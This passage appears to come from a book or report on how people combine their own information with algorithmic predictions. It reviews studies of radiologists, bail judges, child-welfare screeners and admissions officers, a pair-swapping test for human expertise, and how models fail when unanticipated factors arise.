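If people combine their own information badly with the AI's, an organisation can let one or the other decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which of three options was best at each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They assumed that each reading by a radiologist cost $10, and estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition.

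For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. If the cost is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases between the AI and radiologists would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything unaided, and would save $4.90 per patient.

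Withholding the AI's prediction from radiologists can make sense even though they are usually less accurate than the AI. The AI would already have decided the cases in which it was confident, so the radiologists would receive mostly uncertain cases, where seeing the prediction tended to make their judgments worse.

The fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, described earlier, also found it better to divide the cases between people and the AI, but with people still seeing the AI's prediction. So whether to show people the prediction seems to depend on the task, while the evidence for dividing the work is more consistent.

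The calculation would change if radiologists learned to allow for the overlap. If a missed condition were very costly, radiologists who reasoned perfectly would work with the AI's prediction in most cases, although the AI alone would still decide 21% of cases if each missed condition cost $10,000. The calculation also considers one condition at a time and assumes that radiologists would read cases as they did in the experiment, but they might read them differently if they knew they were receiving only the difficult ones.

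### Why the results differ

The Allegheny screeners look better than the bail judges partly because they faced an easier test. The score they saw was sometimes miscalculated, and the researchers compared their decisions with the corrected score. The judges had to improve on an algorithm that was working correctly. If the bail algorithm had mistakenly counted no prior arrests for some defendants, the judges could probably have corrected for the error by reading the criminal history in the report.

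The screeners probably also had better information of their own. A caller may describe something that happened the same day, and the screener can ask questions. The bail judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked the defendant nothing. Such a judge has few facts that the algorithm lacks, and some of them, such as a missing telephone number, are easy to overinterpret. The radiologists had more useful information in the patients' clinical histories, but they still had difficulty combining what they knew with a prediction based on the same X-ray.

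Feedback is poor in all three settings. A bail judge generally doesn't handle the next case of someone she released, and she can't learn whether a person she detained would have come back to court. A screener may hear what an investigation found, but she learns about a family she screened out only if someone calls again. Radiologists often lack a definitive test to check their reading against. The experiment gave them fifty practice X-rays with the AI's predictions, which would have shown them what its output looked like but not how much it duplicated their own reading.

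Stronger incentives have not fixed this. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a chance to earn $120 for accuracy, but this did not significantly change the results. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. Public scrutiny changed how often the judges overrode the algorithm but did not make them better at choosing when to do so.

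Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a period when bail judges received explicit recommendations from an algorithm in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge may find it easier to defend a release that goes wrong if the algorithm had recommended it.

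Allegheny's screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation, but not to investigate a family with a low score. This rule could have discouraged overrides with weak reasons, as Goodwin's requirement to give a reason did in forecasting. It could also have led screeners to investigate families they correctly believed to be safe. The county applied the rule to every referral with a mandatory label, so the data don't allow a direct comparison with screeners who could decide alone.

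## How can one test whether people use facts the model lacks?

Comparing a person's average accuracy with a model's is a poor test of whether the person has facts the model lacks. Most bail judges, for example, did worse than the algorithm, but they may still have had useful facts that it lacked.

Suppose a product's sales differ from their usual level by X + U. The company's database contains X, which is 5, 30, −5 or −30. Only the manager knows U, which is 5 or −5. A model that predicts X is always wrong by 5. The manager remembers only whether X is positive or negative, so she counts it as 15 or −15 and adds U. Her predictions are wrong by 10 or 15. She is always less accurate than the model, but adding U to the model's prediction would remove all of its error.

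A person who beats the model also does not necessarily use facts it lacks. If the model is weak, the person may just make better use of the same data, as some demand planners may have done when they corrected poor forecasts. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a test that does not depend on who is more accurate.

### Swapping predictions within pairs

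Researchers who use the test start by finding pairs of past cases with identical features. No rule based only on those features can tell the two cases in a pair apart, however sophisticated it is. If a person can reliably do so, she must be using something else. The test then has three steps:

1. For each pair, flip a coin. If it lands heads, swap the person's two predictions and leave the outcomes where they are.
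2. Calculate the total error of the predictions after the swaps.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the swapped predictions do at least as well as the real ones, with ties counting half.

If the person relied only on the recorded features and chance, the real predictions should do no better than the swapped ones. This tests whether the prediction and the outcome are independent given those features.

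Suppose a hotline has six pairs of referrals with identical features. The agency investigated all 12, and one child in each pair later went into placement. A screener had predicted placement for one referral in each pair, and she was right all six times. If she had been guessing between the two referrals in each pair, her chance of getting all six right would have been 1 in 2⁶ = 64, or 1.6%. She could still be less accurate than the model overall, for instance if she predicts placement for far too many other families.

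A pair is informative only if the two families differ in both prediction and outcome. If the screener predicted placement for both families, or neither child went into placement, swapping the predictions doesn't change the number of errors. In an informative pair, a swap either adds one false alarm and one missed case or removes one of each. The result therefore doesn't depend on how an agency weighs the two kinds of error.

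### Physicians and patients with bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to the emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract described earlier, using all 3,617 patients seen at three hospitals from 2014 to 2018. They treated a decision to admit someone as a prediction of an adverse outcome. An adverse outcome meant that the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

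The physicians admitted 86% of patients, although about 42% had an adverse outcome, so their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford Score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of those who had adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. From these figures alone, a hospital might conclude that the physicians added nothing to the score.

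The swapping test gave a different answer. The table shows how often physicians admitted the right patient in the informative pairs.

| Pairs used | Informative pairs | Right patient admitted | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 5 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 13 | 12 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 23 | 21 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 42 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 70 | 66 | below 0.001 |

The patients in each pair had identical features, except in 265 of the 1,808 pairs in the last row.

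The first row is close to the hotline example, but with one mistake. Someone guessing would get all six pairs right with probability 1/64 and exactly five right with probability 6/64. Counting half of the five-correct results, because they tie with the observed one, gives 4/64, or about 0.06, which is weak evidence. With 1,000 pairs, the evidence is very strong, even though only 44 of them were informative. The number was so small because the physicians admitted so many patients that they usually admitted both members of a pair.

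The test does not show what the physicians knew. They may have known, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. The score does not use this fact, and the patient's electronic record may not contain it.

The test also assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome, which is not quite true here. A patient in hospital may receive urgent treatment for bleeding that would have stopped on its own at home. The treatment would then count as an adverse outcome, even though admission led to it. This risk is smaller because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on treatment, and because the researchers could see when discharged patients returned to the same hospital system.

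### Pairs that are only nearly identical

Exact matches between cases are rare when a model has many features or measures them finely. Suppose two patients' records differ only in that one has slightly less haemoglobin, and the physician admits that one. If the admitted patient turns out to be sicker and the two are treated as an exact match, the physician will seem to have private information, even though the haemoglobin difference was in the data.

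Alur and colleagues calculated how much harm such pairs can do. If the person has no private information, the chance that the test wrongly finds some is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ] + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen cut-off, such as 5%, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of swapped datasets. In a perfectly matched pair, the two possible arrangements of the person's predictions are equally likely, and ε measures how far the worst pair departs from that 50:50 chance. If the worst pair is 51:49, so that ε is 0.01, six pairs add up to 6 percentage points to the risk of a false finding. A hundred pairs could add as many as 63 points, which makes the guarantee useless, although the true risk may be much lower. Researchers therefore face a trade-off, because using more pairs provides more evidence but usually means accepting worse matches.

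If people treat similar cases similarly, more data make the matches closer, but the improvement is slow when there are many features. In Alur and colleagues' analysis, the gap between matched cases shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of cases and d the number of features. With nine continuous features, halving the gap would take about 512 times as many cases. This form of the test is impractical for a model with 461 features, like the one in Colorado.

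A simpler option is to match cases by the model's score instead of its inputs. When Alur and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients, the physicians were right in 36 of 39 informative pairs. But this version only shows that people add something to that particular score, and they might do so just by combining the nine recorded facts better than the score does. Researchers can also train one model with the person's predictions as an input and another without them, then compare the two on new cases.

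### Letting human judgement count only where it helps

Even with a clear result, an organisation does not know which cases people can help with. Groups of identical cases are often too small for it to find out. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose using larger groups of cases that a chosen class of models cannot usefully tell apart. Within such a group, the predictions of every model in the class have almost no correlation with the outcome. The organisation then checks whether the person's predictions correlate with the outcome.

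Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients. In each group, 40 patients have a bad outcome, so the best the models can do is give everyone a risk of 40%. A physician predicted a bad outcome for 40 patients in each group.

| | Bad outcomes among the 40 she predicted | Bad outcomes among the other 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 28 | 12 |
| Group B | 16 | 24 |

In group A, the risk is 70% for the patients she picked and 20% for the others, so the system should use her judgement. In group B, the risk is 40% whether or not she picked the patient, so her judgement should have no weight. Using it in group A reduces the average squared error from 0.24 to 0.18. The researchers prove that the improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between the person's prediction and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. Here the covariance is 0.12, so the bound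 is 4 × 0.12², or about 0.058, slightly below the actual gain of 0.06.

The person supplies the information and a rule fitted to past cases determines its weight, as when people are asked only for their adjustment.

In one test, people looked at photographs of teams that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and predicted whether each team had succeeded. A model using 33 features of the photographs was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best group of people. But when the researchers grouped photographs that small decision trees could not tell apart, people's predictions were informative about which teams had succeeded in every group.

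### What it adds for X-rays and bleeding

Alur and colleagues also used this approach to study eight leading algorithms that looked for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays. A majority vote of five radiologists determined the correct answers. Overall, the algorithms were about as accurate as the three other radiologists they were compared with.

All eight algorithms reported atelectasis in 148 patients (29.6%), so their outputs could not separate the patients in this group who had it from those who did not. The table shows the number of correct answers in this group, calculated from the published percentages.

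| | Correct among 106 with atelectasis | Correct among 42 without it | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

The researchers conclude that the radiologists outperformed the algorithms in this group. They base this on a correlation measure that is zero for anyone who gives the same answer for every patient. But the radiologists gave few, if any, more correct answers in total than the algorithms. Using the first radiologist's answers instead of the algorithms' would have removed 18 false alarms but missed 17 real cases.

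The radiologists' opinions are more useful for adjusting a probability. In this group, 72% of patients had atelectasis. The rate was 79% when the first radiologist saw it and 49% otherwise. Results were similar for two of the four other conditions studied, and there were too few data to be sure about the other two.

These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they contributed skill in reading it, not facts the algorithms lacked. A better algorithm might learn that skill. Some of the agreement may also reflect habits that radiologists share, since other radiologists' opinions defined the correct answers.

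For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues formed seven groups that small decision trees could not usefully divide further. In 724 patients set aside for testing, the physicians' decisions helped predict outcomes within groups. But using those decisions in every group reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, not a significant improvement.

The researchers then considered simple rules under which a hospital would, for each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician. With seven groups, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 such rules.

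| Rule | Decisions automated | Patients with adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide every case | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the highest-risk group automatically | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physicians decide in one group only | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The last rule relies on physicians only for the group in which their judgement added most, about 14% of patients. It would avoid many unnecessary admissions, but it falls short of the 99% sensitivity that clinical guidelines expect. It would have sent home about eight of the roughly 300 test patients with adverse outcomes, compared with one for the physicians. The rules that look best are likely to do somewhat worse on new patients, because the researchers compared all 2,187 rules on the same 724 patients.

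### Advisers at Georgia State University

The swapping test is harder to interpret when people act to change an outcome rather than just predict it. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied a trial at Georgia State University in which 520 of 1,037 students received intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk, and the rest received the usual advising. After six years, significantly more of the intensively advised students had graduated.

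Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with the first group. For each meeting, the advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they used, such as correcting a student's schedule, and sometimes added a note. Schechtman and colleagues wanted to know whether the advisers chose interventions using facts that were not in the students' records.

They ran the test on 424 students whose data were complete enough, and who had attended 3,507 of the meetings. They paired students whose records at enrolment were similar, and swapped the data on whether each had received a given intervention. They looked for links between interventions and worse results as well as better ones. If an adviser notices that a student is in trouble and steps in, that student may do worse than others with the same records, even if the help works.

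Five kinds of intervention passed:

| Intervention | Result compared with similar students |
|---|---|
| Developing a degree plan | More likely to have high grades that term |
| Asking the student to make an appointment | Less likely to have high grades |
| Correcting the student's schedule | Less likely to have high grades |
| Warning about progress towards the degree | Less likely to have high grades |
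| Recommending a schedule | More likely to enrol the next term |

The evidence is not strong. After correction for the number of tests, the p-values were between 0.04 and 0.05. The pairs were also not exact matches, which can produce false findings. None of the interventions passed the test when the researchers compared first-year advising with results after four years.

The result also depends on which features are used to match cases. The researchers had no record of the software's risk scores, so they matched students on what the university knew about them at enrollment. An adviser who responded to poor grades from the previous term could therefore seem to be using private knowledge, even if the software had those grades too.

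The advisers' notes are better evidence that they used facts from outside the records. Some notes described money or family problems. One student had lost a place in courses through non-payment and had no books, and another had no permanent home while their mother looked for housing. Other notes covered career plans. For example, one adviser explained the grade requirements to a student who hoped to enter nursing but was struggling with mathematics. The reason advisers gave most often for asking a student to make an appointment was low engagement, such as a missed meeting.

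Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of all interventions were plausibly targeted in this way, because the five kinds that passed the test made up 5,615 of the 8,385 recorded. This estimate is generous, since it counts every use of those five kinds, and advisers routinely recommended a schedule to most students. But a kind of intervention may fail the test simply because it is rare and produces few informative pairs.

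### Why passing the test does not prove expertise

Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of a fact outside the data, and that fact is part of why it helps. For example, one student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes in nearby buildings.

When all three conditions hold, the action and the outcome will be related among students with the same records, unless two effects cancel out exactly. Passing the test is therefore necessary for expert targeting, provided there are enough data to detect the relationship, but it is not sufficient.

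Suppose that, among students with identical records, 90% of those who receive a recommended schedule enrol again, compared with 80% of the others. The advisers may have picked the students whom a schedule would help most. Or schedules may help everyone equally, and the advisers may have handed them out at random. Or schedules may help nobody, and the students who ask for one may already be planning to return. All three explanations fit these figures, and all three would pass the test with enough students.

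Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of the records, actions and outcomes alone can establish expert targeting. The notes can show what an adviser had in mind, but not whether acting on it helped. They also show that some students came to their advisers specifically to discuss the next term's schedule, which makes the third explanation a real concern.

An experiment could separate the explanations. Advisers would first name the students they think need a recommended schedule, and the university would then give one to a random half of those students and a random half of the rest. If schedules helped the named students more than others with the same records, this would show that the advisers know whom to help. The Georgia State trial could not show this because it randomised the whole advising programme, software and advisers together.

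## What goes wrong when a factor arises that nobody anticipated?

An unanticipated factor is an influence, such as a pandemic, that neither the model's builders nor its users planned for. Training a model, weighting a person's adjustments and testing for private knowledge all depend on past cases, so all three can fail when such a factor arises. The damage depends largely on whether the person adjusting the prediction notices the factor and can judge the size of its effect.

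### Noticing a new factor and judging its size

In the earlier sales example, the model has data on A but not B, and predicts 211. The manager knows B is 100, which adds 75 units, so she forecasts 286. Now suppose roadworks near the shops lower expected demand by 60 units, to 226.

If the manager knows about the roadworks, and sales fell by about 60 units during similar works two years ago, she can subtract 60 and forecast 226. The roadworks are then an ordinary case of something the model leaves out, like Meehl's broken leg. A person has a clear advantage over a model here, because she can adjust the forecast before any sales data reflect the change.

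She may instead know about the roadworks but have nothing to compare them with. Suppose she thinks the loss could be anything from zero to 120 units, with every figure equally likely. Her best forecast is still 226, because the average loss is 60, but it is now much less reliable. If her typical error is normally 20, it doubles to 40. An adjustment moves the forecast without widening the range around it, so she should report the wider range too. The company can then, for example, place a small first order and reorder later. If she couldn't even tell whether the roadworks would raise or lower sales, the right adjustment might be zero, but she should still report the wider range.

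If she doesn't know about the roadworks, she forecasts 286. The table compares her forecast with three others.

| Forecast | Units | Error when expected demand is 226 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 211 | 15 |
| Model, adjusted correctly for B | 286 | 60 |
| Average of the model and a manager who misjudges A | 235.5 | 9.5 |
| Model, adjusted for B and the roadworks | 226 | 0 |

The manager who used her knowledge of B correctly has the largest error. Experiments have shown that the habit of splitting the difference is harmful, but the manager who did this and also misjudged A comes within 10 units because her mistakes happen to cancel out.

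Adjusting for B still helps on average when, whatever the value of B, unseen factors are as likely to raise demand as to lower it. If the unseen factor had raised demand by 60 units instead of lowering it, the adjusted forecast would again have been wrong by 60, but the model would have been wrong by 135. Over these two cases, the average squared error is 3,600 with the adjustment and 9,225 without it. The model is more accurate only when the unseen factor cancels more than half of the adjustment.

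Adjusting does more lasting harm if the new factor weakens the effect of what the manager knows about. Suppose B measures the size of a promotion, and the roadworks keep away the shoppers it was meant to attract. If each unit of B now adds 0.15 units of demand instead of 0.75, expected demand is again 226. From one month's sales of this product, the manager could not tell whether the promotion had become less effective or demand had fallen by 60 units regardless of promotion. But for a product with the same A and no promotion, expected demand would be 211 if the promotion had become less effective and 151 if demand had fallen generally. Even a manager who has found out about the roadworks could therefore apply the wrong correction to her other products.

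Her adjustment increased the error by 20% of sales, by the measure researchers use to score adjustments in firms. If she sees that result and still hasn't heard about the roadworks, she may wrongly conclude that B hardly matters and stop adjusting for it.

### Why the usual aids give no warning

Score factors cover only the model's features, so the list for this product would be the same with or without the roadworks. Telling the manager which features the model uses, or reminding her of the ones it lacks, draws her attention to B. But nobody can remind her of a factor that nobody has thought of, and a reminder about B might lead her to think that nothing else is missing.

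Similar past cases would make matters worse. If the manager looked up months in which A was about 50 and B about 100, she would find average sales of about 286. Those figures are accurate, but they come from months without roadworks, so they would seem to confirm a forecast that the roadworks had made wrong.

Confidence figures have the same weakness because they are normally based on past errors. If her adjusted forecasts have had a typical error of 20, a 95% range around 286 runs from about 247 to 325. With the roadworks, sales would fall inside that range only about 15% of the time.

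Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who receive little feedback on a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. This is a poor test when a new factor arises. If neither the person nor the model accounts for it, they may well agree, and the agreement will make both seem more reliable.

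Software can sometimes detect that conditions have changed, depending on the kind of distribution shift. Under covariate shift, which Chiang and Yin (2021) study in *You'd Better Stop!*, the mix of features changes but the relationship between features and outcome does not. A hotline that starts taking calls from a new district might see many more large families, and software could detect this from the features alone. The roadworks change the relationship instead. A is still 50, an ordinary value, so the model's inputs look normal. Software can detect the problem only from the sales figures, unless somebody reports it.

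### Apartments with too many bathrooms

Experimenters can't easily introduce an unexpected factor that affects real outcomes, but they can show people cases for which a model is badly suited. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 online workers to predict the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side.

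Participants saw eight facts about each apartment. Most also saw a prediction from a model that used either two of the facts or all eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. The two-feature model's rule was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The eight-feature model kept these weights and added six more. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed between groups.

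In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it valued the apartment with two bathrooms at $1.19 million. That apartment had sold for $649,000, so the model was wrong by $541,000, or 83%. The model valued the apartment with three bathrooms at about $1.5 million, but the researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price.

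People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but on ordinary apartments they did not follow it more closely than people given an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden. On those apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, and would have been more accurate still if they had copied its predictions. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, people with a model improved on its prediction but made larger errors than people without one, presumably because the model's inflated prediction pulled their estimates up.

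Seeing the model's workings made people correct it less on the apartment with three bathrooms. The published test statistics imply that these people stayed about $37,000 closer to the model's prediction, on average, than people who saw only the prediction. The difference is modest, since individual answers typically varied by about $200,000. The evidence from the apartment with two bathrooms is less clear. People who saw the workings made larger errors on it, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

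Three further experiments tested whether the effect was real and what caused it. The table shows how much less people departed from the model's prediction when they could see its workings. The figures are in standard deviations of people's answers, calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 726 sq ft | One bedroom, three bathrooms, 350 sq ft |
|---|---|---|
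| Original prices | 0.19 | – |
| Prices scaled down to typical US levels | 0.34 | – |
| People made their own predictions first | 0.01 (not significant) | – |
| No message about unusual features | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Message about unusual features | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.16 (not significant) |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. Someone looking at a screen full of weights and sums may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. People may also have anchored on their own guess of what the model would predict, which stayed on the screen while they estimated the price. Those who could see the model's workings made guesses closer to its inflated prediction.

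The effect disappeared when people predicted all the prices before they heard about the model. They had looked at each apartment without the model's weights to distract them, and the figure on their screen was now their own first estimate. The effect returned in the last experiment even though people no longer guessed the model's prediction, which suggests that anchoring on that guess was not the whole explanation.

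In the last experiment, half of the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message increased their departure from the model by about a third of a standard deviation and removed most or all of the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings. The researchers take this as support for the idea that the workings had distracted people. But the message also asked participants to take the combination into account, so it told them to adjust as well as pointing out the combination. Both apartments were invented, so the experiment can't show whether anyone adjusted by the right amount.

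The effect may also have a simpler explanation. A person who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may accept this as a fact about the market and apply it to the third bathroom too.

Visible workings did help the researchers, who saw from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms and used this to design the test. Visible workings seem better suited to inspecting a model in advance for cases it will handle badly than to predicting one price after another. But such an inspection can only reveal problems with the facts the model uses, so it would not have revealed the roadworks.

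### People on unfamiliar ground

The apartments were rare exceptions among ordinary cases, but sometimes a whole group of cases is unfamiliar to the model, for instance when an agency starts to serve a new population. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, expected people to be particularly helpful with such groups, because human intuition might still work when the patterns a model has learned no longer apply.

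They trained the models for two tasks only on defendants in their mid-twenties or older. One task was to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and the other was to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For the third task, predicting a person's profession from an online biography, they trained the model only on longer biographies. Participants then judged ten cases like those in the training data and ten from the group left out. The table compares people working without a model with the model working alone.

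| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The models' accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points on unfamiliar cases, and people's accuracy fell by about 5 points in the two tasks about defendants. The test cases were split evenly between the two outcomes, so a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time. Neither the people nor the models did much better than that with young defendants.

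In all three tasks, people who worked with a model did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people were never significantly better than the model. In the release task, the gap shrank mainly because people agreed less often with the model's wrong predictions. In the biography task, it shrank mainly because they rejected fewer of its correct predictions, perhaps because short biographies left them less sure of their own answers.

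The study probably exaggerates how much a model's accuracy falls in practice, because Liu and colleagues chose the groups and the sample of test cases partly to make the fall large. The participants also had no facts that the model lacked, whereas a judge who had dealt with many young defendants might have. Still, the results give reason not to assume that people become more reliable when a model becomes less reliable.

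The study also tested interactive explanations. Participants could change a defendant's age or number of prior arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see how the prediction changed. In the tasks about defendants, participants found interactive explanations more useful than a fixed display. But the interactive explanations did not make participants more accurate in any task, or less likely to accept wrong predictions. In an exploratory analysis of the tasks about defendants, people with interactive explanations were more likely to name age and race as important, and they made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Like a factor list, the tool showed how the prediction depended on the model's features, but it could not show that the model's training data included no young defendants.

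### A pandemic and an admissions score

The admissions office at a highly selective American university had a tool for scoring applicants that relied heavily on standardised test scores. When the Covid-19 pandemic led universities to make the tests optional, far fewer applicants supplied scores, and the tool became ineffective. Applications rose at the same time, so staff had less time for each one.

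The change was obvious, but it would have been hard to adjust for. If an applicant had no test results, an admissions officer would have had to work out what the old tool's score would otherwise have been. The university replaced the tool instead. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes two new models that ignored test scores and predicted whether the university would admit an applicant.

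A common problem after a shock is that older data provide more training examples, but conditions may have changed since. One model learned only from the 2020–21 admissions cycle, and the other also learned from 2019–20. In a test on earlier applications, the model with more data was slightly more accurate. The models ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 87% to 88% of the time in the regular round of 2020–21, and 81% to 82% of the time in the early round of 2021–22. The two rounds attract different applicants, so this drop does not measure the effect of the pandemic.

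Both models scored applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the regular round of 2021–22. The average difference across all applicants was about one and a half points. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. If the officers relied heavily on the score, applicants would have done better when the officers saw the higher of the two.

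Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which is not significantly different from zero. The effect also did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions largely did not depend on which score they saw.

The experiment could rule out only effects larger than about one percentage point, and an effect of that size would matter to applicants. Among applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4% of those for whom officers saw the lower score. An increase of one percentage point would have raised their chances by about a quarter.

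The experiment also doesn't show that experts respond well to a model's uncertainty, because the officers saw a single score and no sign that another model disagreed. Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether the officers gave the score little weight or used it but ignored small differences. If they gave it little weight, their decisions would suffer little from a faulty score but also benefit little from an accurate one. The study can't show whether the officers' judgement improved the decisions either. Selecting a class serves several aims at once, so there is no correct answer to compare the decisions with.

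### Warnings about unusual cases

The message about bathrooms worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. Software can look for unusual cases by measuring how far a new case is from the training data. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, turned a measure of this kind into a confidence score for medical predictions. In their user study, the score helped participants trust only the results with high scores.

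Disregarding a prediction makes sense if the person has a better source of information. Otherwise, she may do better to keep the prediction and adjust it more than usual. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people do this. The team, which includes all three researchers who earlier found that people tend to give an algorithm a constant weight, found a similar habit. People adjusted predictions by about the same amount whether or not a case resembled the training data, although the unusual cases called for larger adjustments.

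If the right adjustment is 10 units for ordinary cases and 50 for unusual ones, someone who adjusts by 30 for both will be wrong by 20 every time. In the experiment, people who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases were 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind.

A warning that a case was unusual reduced people's distance from the best prediction by 35% on average. An "endorsement", which told people that a case was similar to the training data, reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%. People also need to know when a large adjustment is unnecessary, so the endorsement is useful, though easy to overlook. These improvements are substantial, but they don't remove the problem. If people started out 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case, a 49% reduction would still leave them about 24% to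 41% further away.

A workplace would have to decide how unusual a case must be to trigger a warning. Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are so unusual that the model's prediction is badly wrong. A system that flags 8 of them and 5% of the other cases will produce about 58 warnings, only 8 of them for serious errors. People who see that most warnings lead to nothing may start to ignore them. With hundreds of features, as at a child-welfare hotline, almost every family will be unusual in some respect, so it matters which features the software compares.

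A warning also does little to help people decide how much to adjust. An estate agent may learn from it that an apartment has an unusual number of bathrooms, but not how much buyers will pay for the third. Software that examines only the model's inputs would not have flagged the product affected by roadworks, because the inputs for that product were normal.

### Recording why people override the model

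The people who handle individual cases will sometimes be the first in an organisation to learn of a new factor. One shop manager might hear about roadworks from a customer and lower her forecast, while nine other managers in her district know nothing about them. If she records her reason and somebody reads it that week, the company can alert the others. Otherwise, her information helps with only one forecast. Asking for a reason can also discourage needless changes, as Goodwin found with forecasters.

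Written reasons for departing from a score might have exposed the fault in Allegheny County's risk scores. Screeners often departed from the wrong scores, and the files they read contained the correct facts. If several had written that the score seemed too low for a family with a long history, a supervisor could have asked the technical staff to check the calculation. The screeners could have reported the problem without knowing that a database query was returning zeros.

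A list of standard reasons for adjusting a prediction would work badly here, since it can't include a factor nobody anticipated. A planner in a hurry would probably choose "other" or the nearest familiar category. A short written note is more useful, but someone has to read it in time to act.

Records of overrides also miss any factor that everyone has overlooked. A company can detect some of these factors from its forecast errors. If a product's sales normally vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 20 units, the forecast will be at least 60 units too high by chance about once in 740 months. A company with 1,000 such products would see one or two errors this large every month and could not infer much from any one of them. But if the forecasts for 20 products sold in the same district were all 60 units too high in the same month, chance would be very unlikely to explain it.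 Comparing errors across related products can therefore reveal a new factor long before the errors for a single product do.

### When to suspend the model

An organisation that discovers a serious new factor can stop using the model until its developers have rebuilt it. Whether this helps depends on how accurate people are without the model. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, people without a model were more accurate than people with one, so not showing the prediction would have been better. On ordinary apartments, people without a model were less accurate, so withdrawing it altogether would have improved a few predictions but made most of them worse. With young defendants, suspending the model would have achieved little, because people alone were about as inaccurate as the model.

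The right response also depends on whether the new factor has changed the effects of the facts the model uses. If roadworks take about 60 units off the sales of every product, the model still accounts correctly for A, so the manager should keep its prediction and subtract 60. If she had to forecast without the model, she would lose its help with A and gain nothing. But a pandemic may change the effect of A, for example if A measures the number of commuters who pass the shop and they now buy different things. A single correction will then be wrong for most products, and the case for suspending the model is much stronger. The admissions tool had a similar problem, since it depended on a fact that many applicants no longer supplied.

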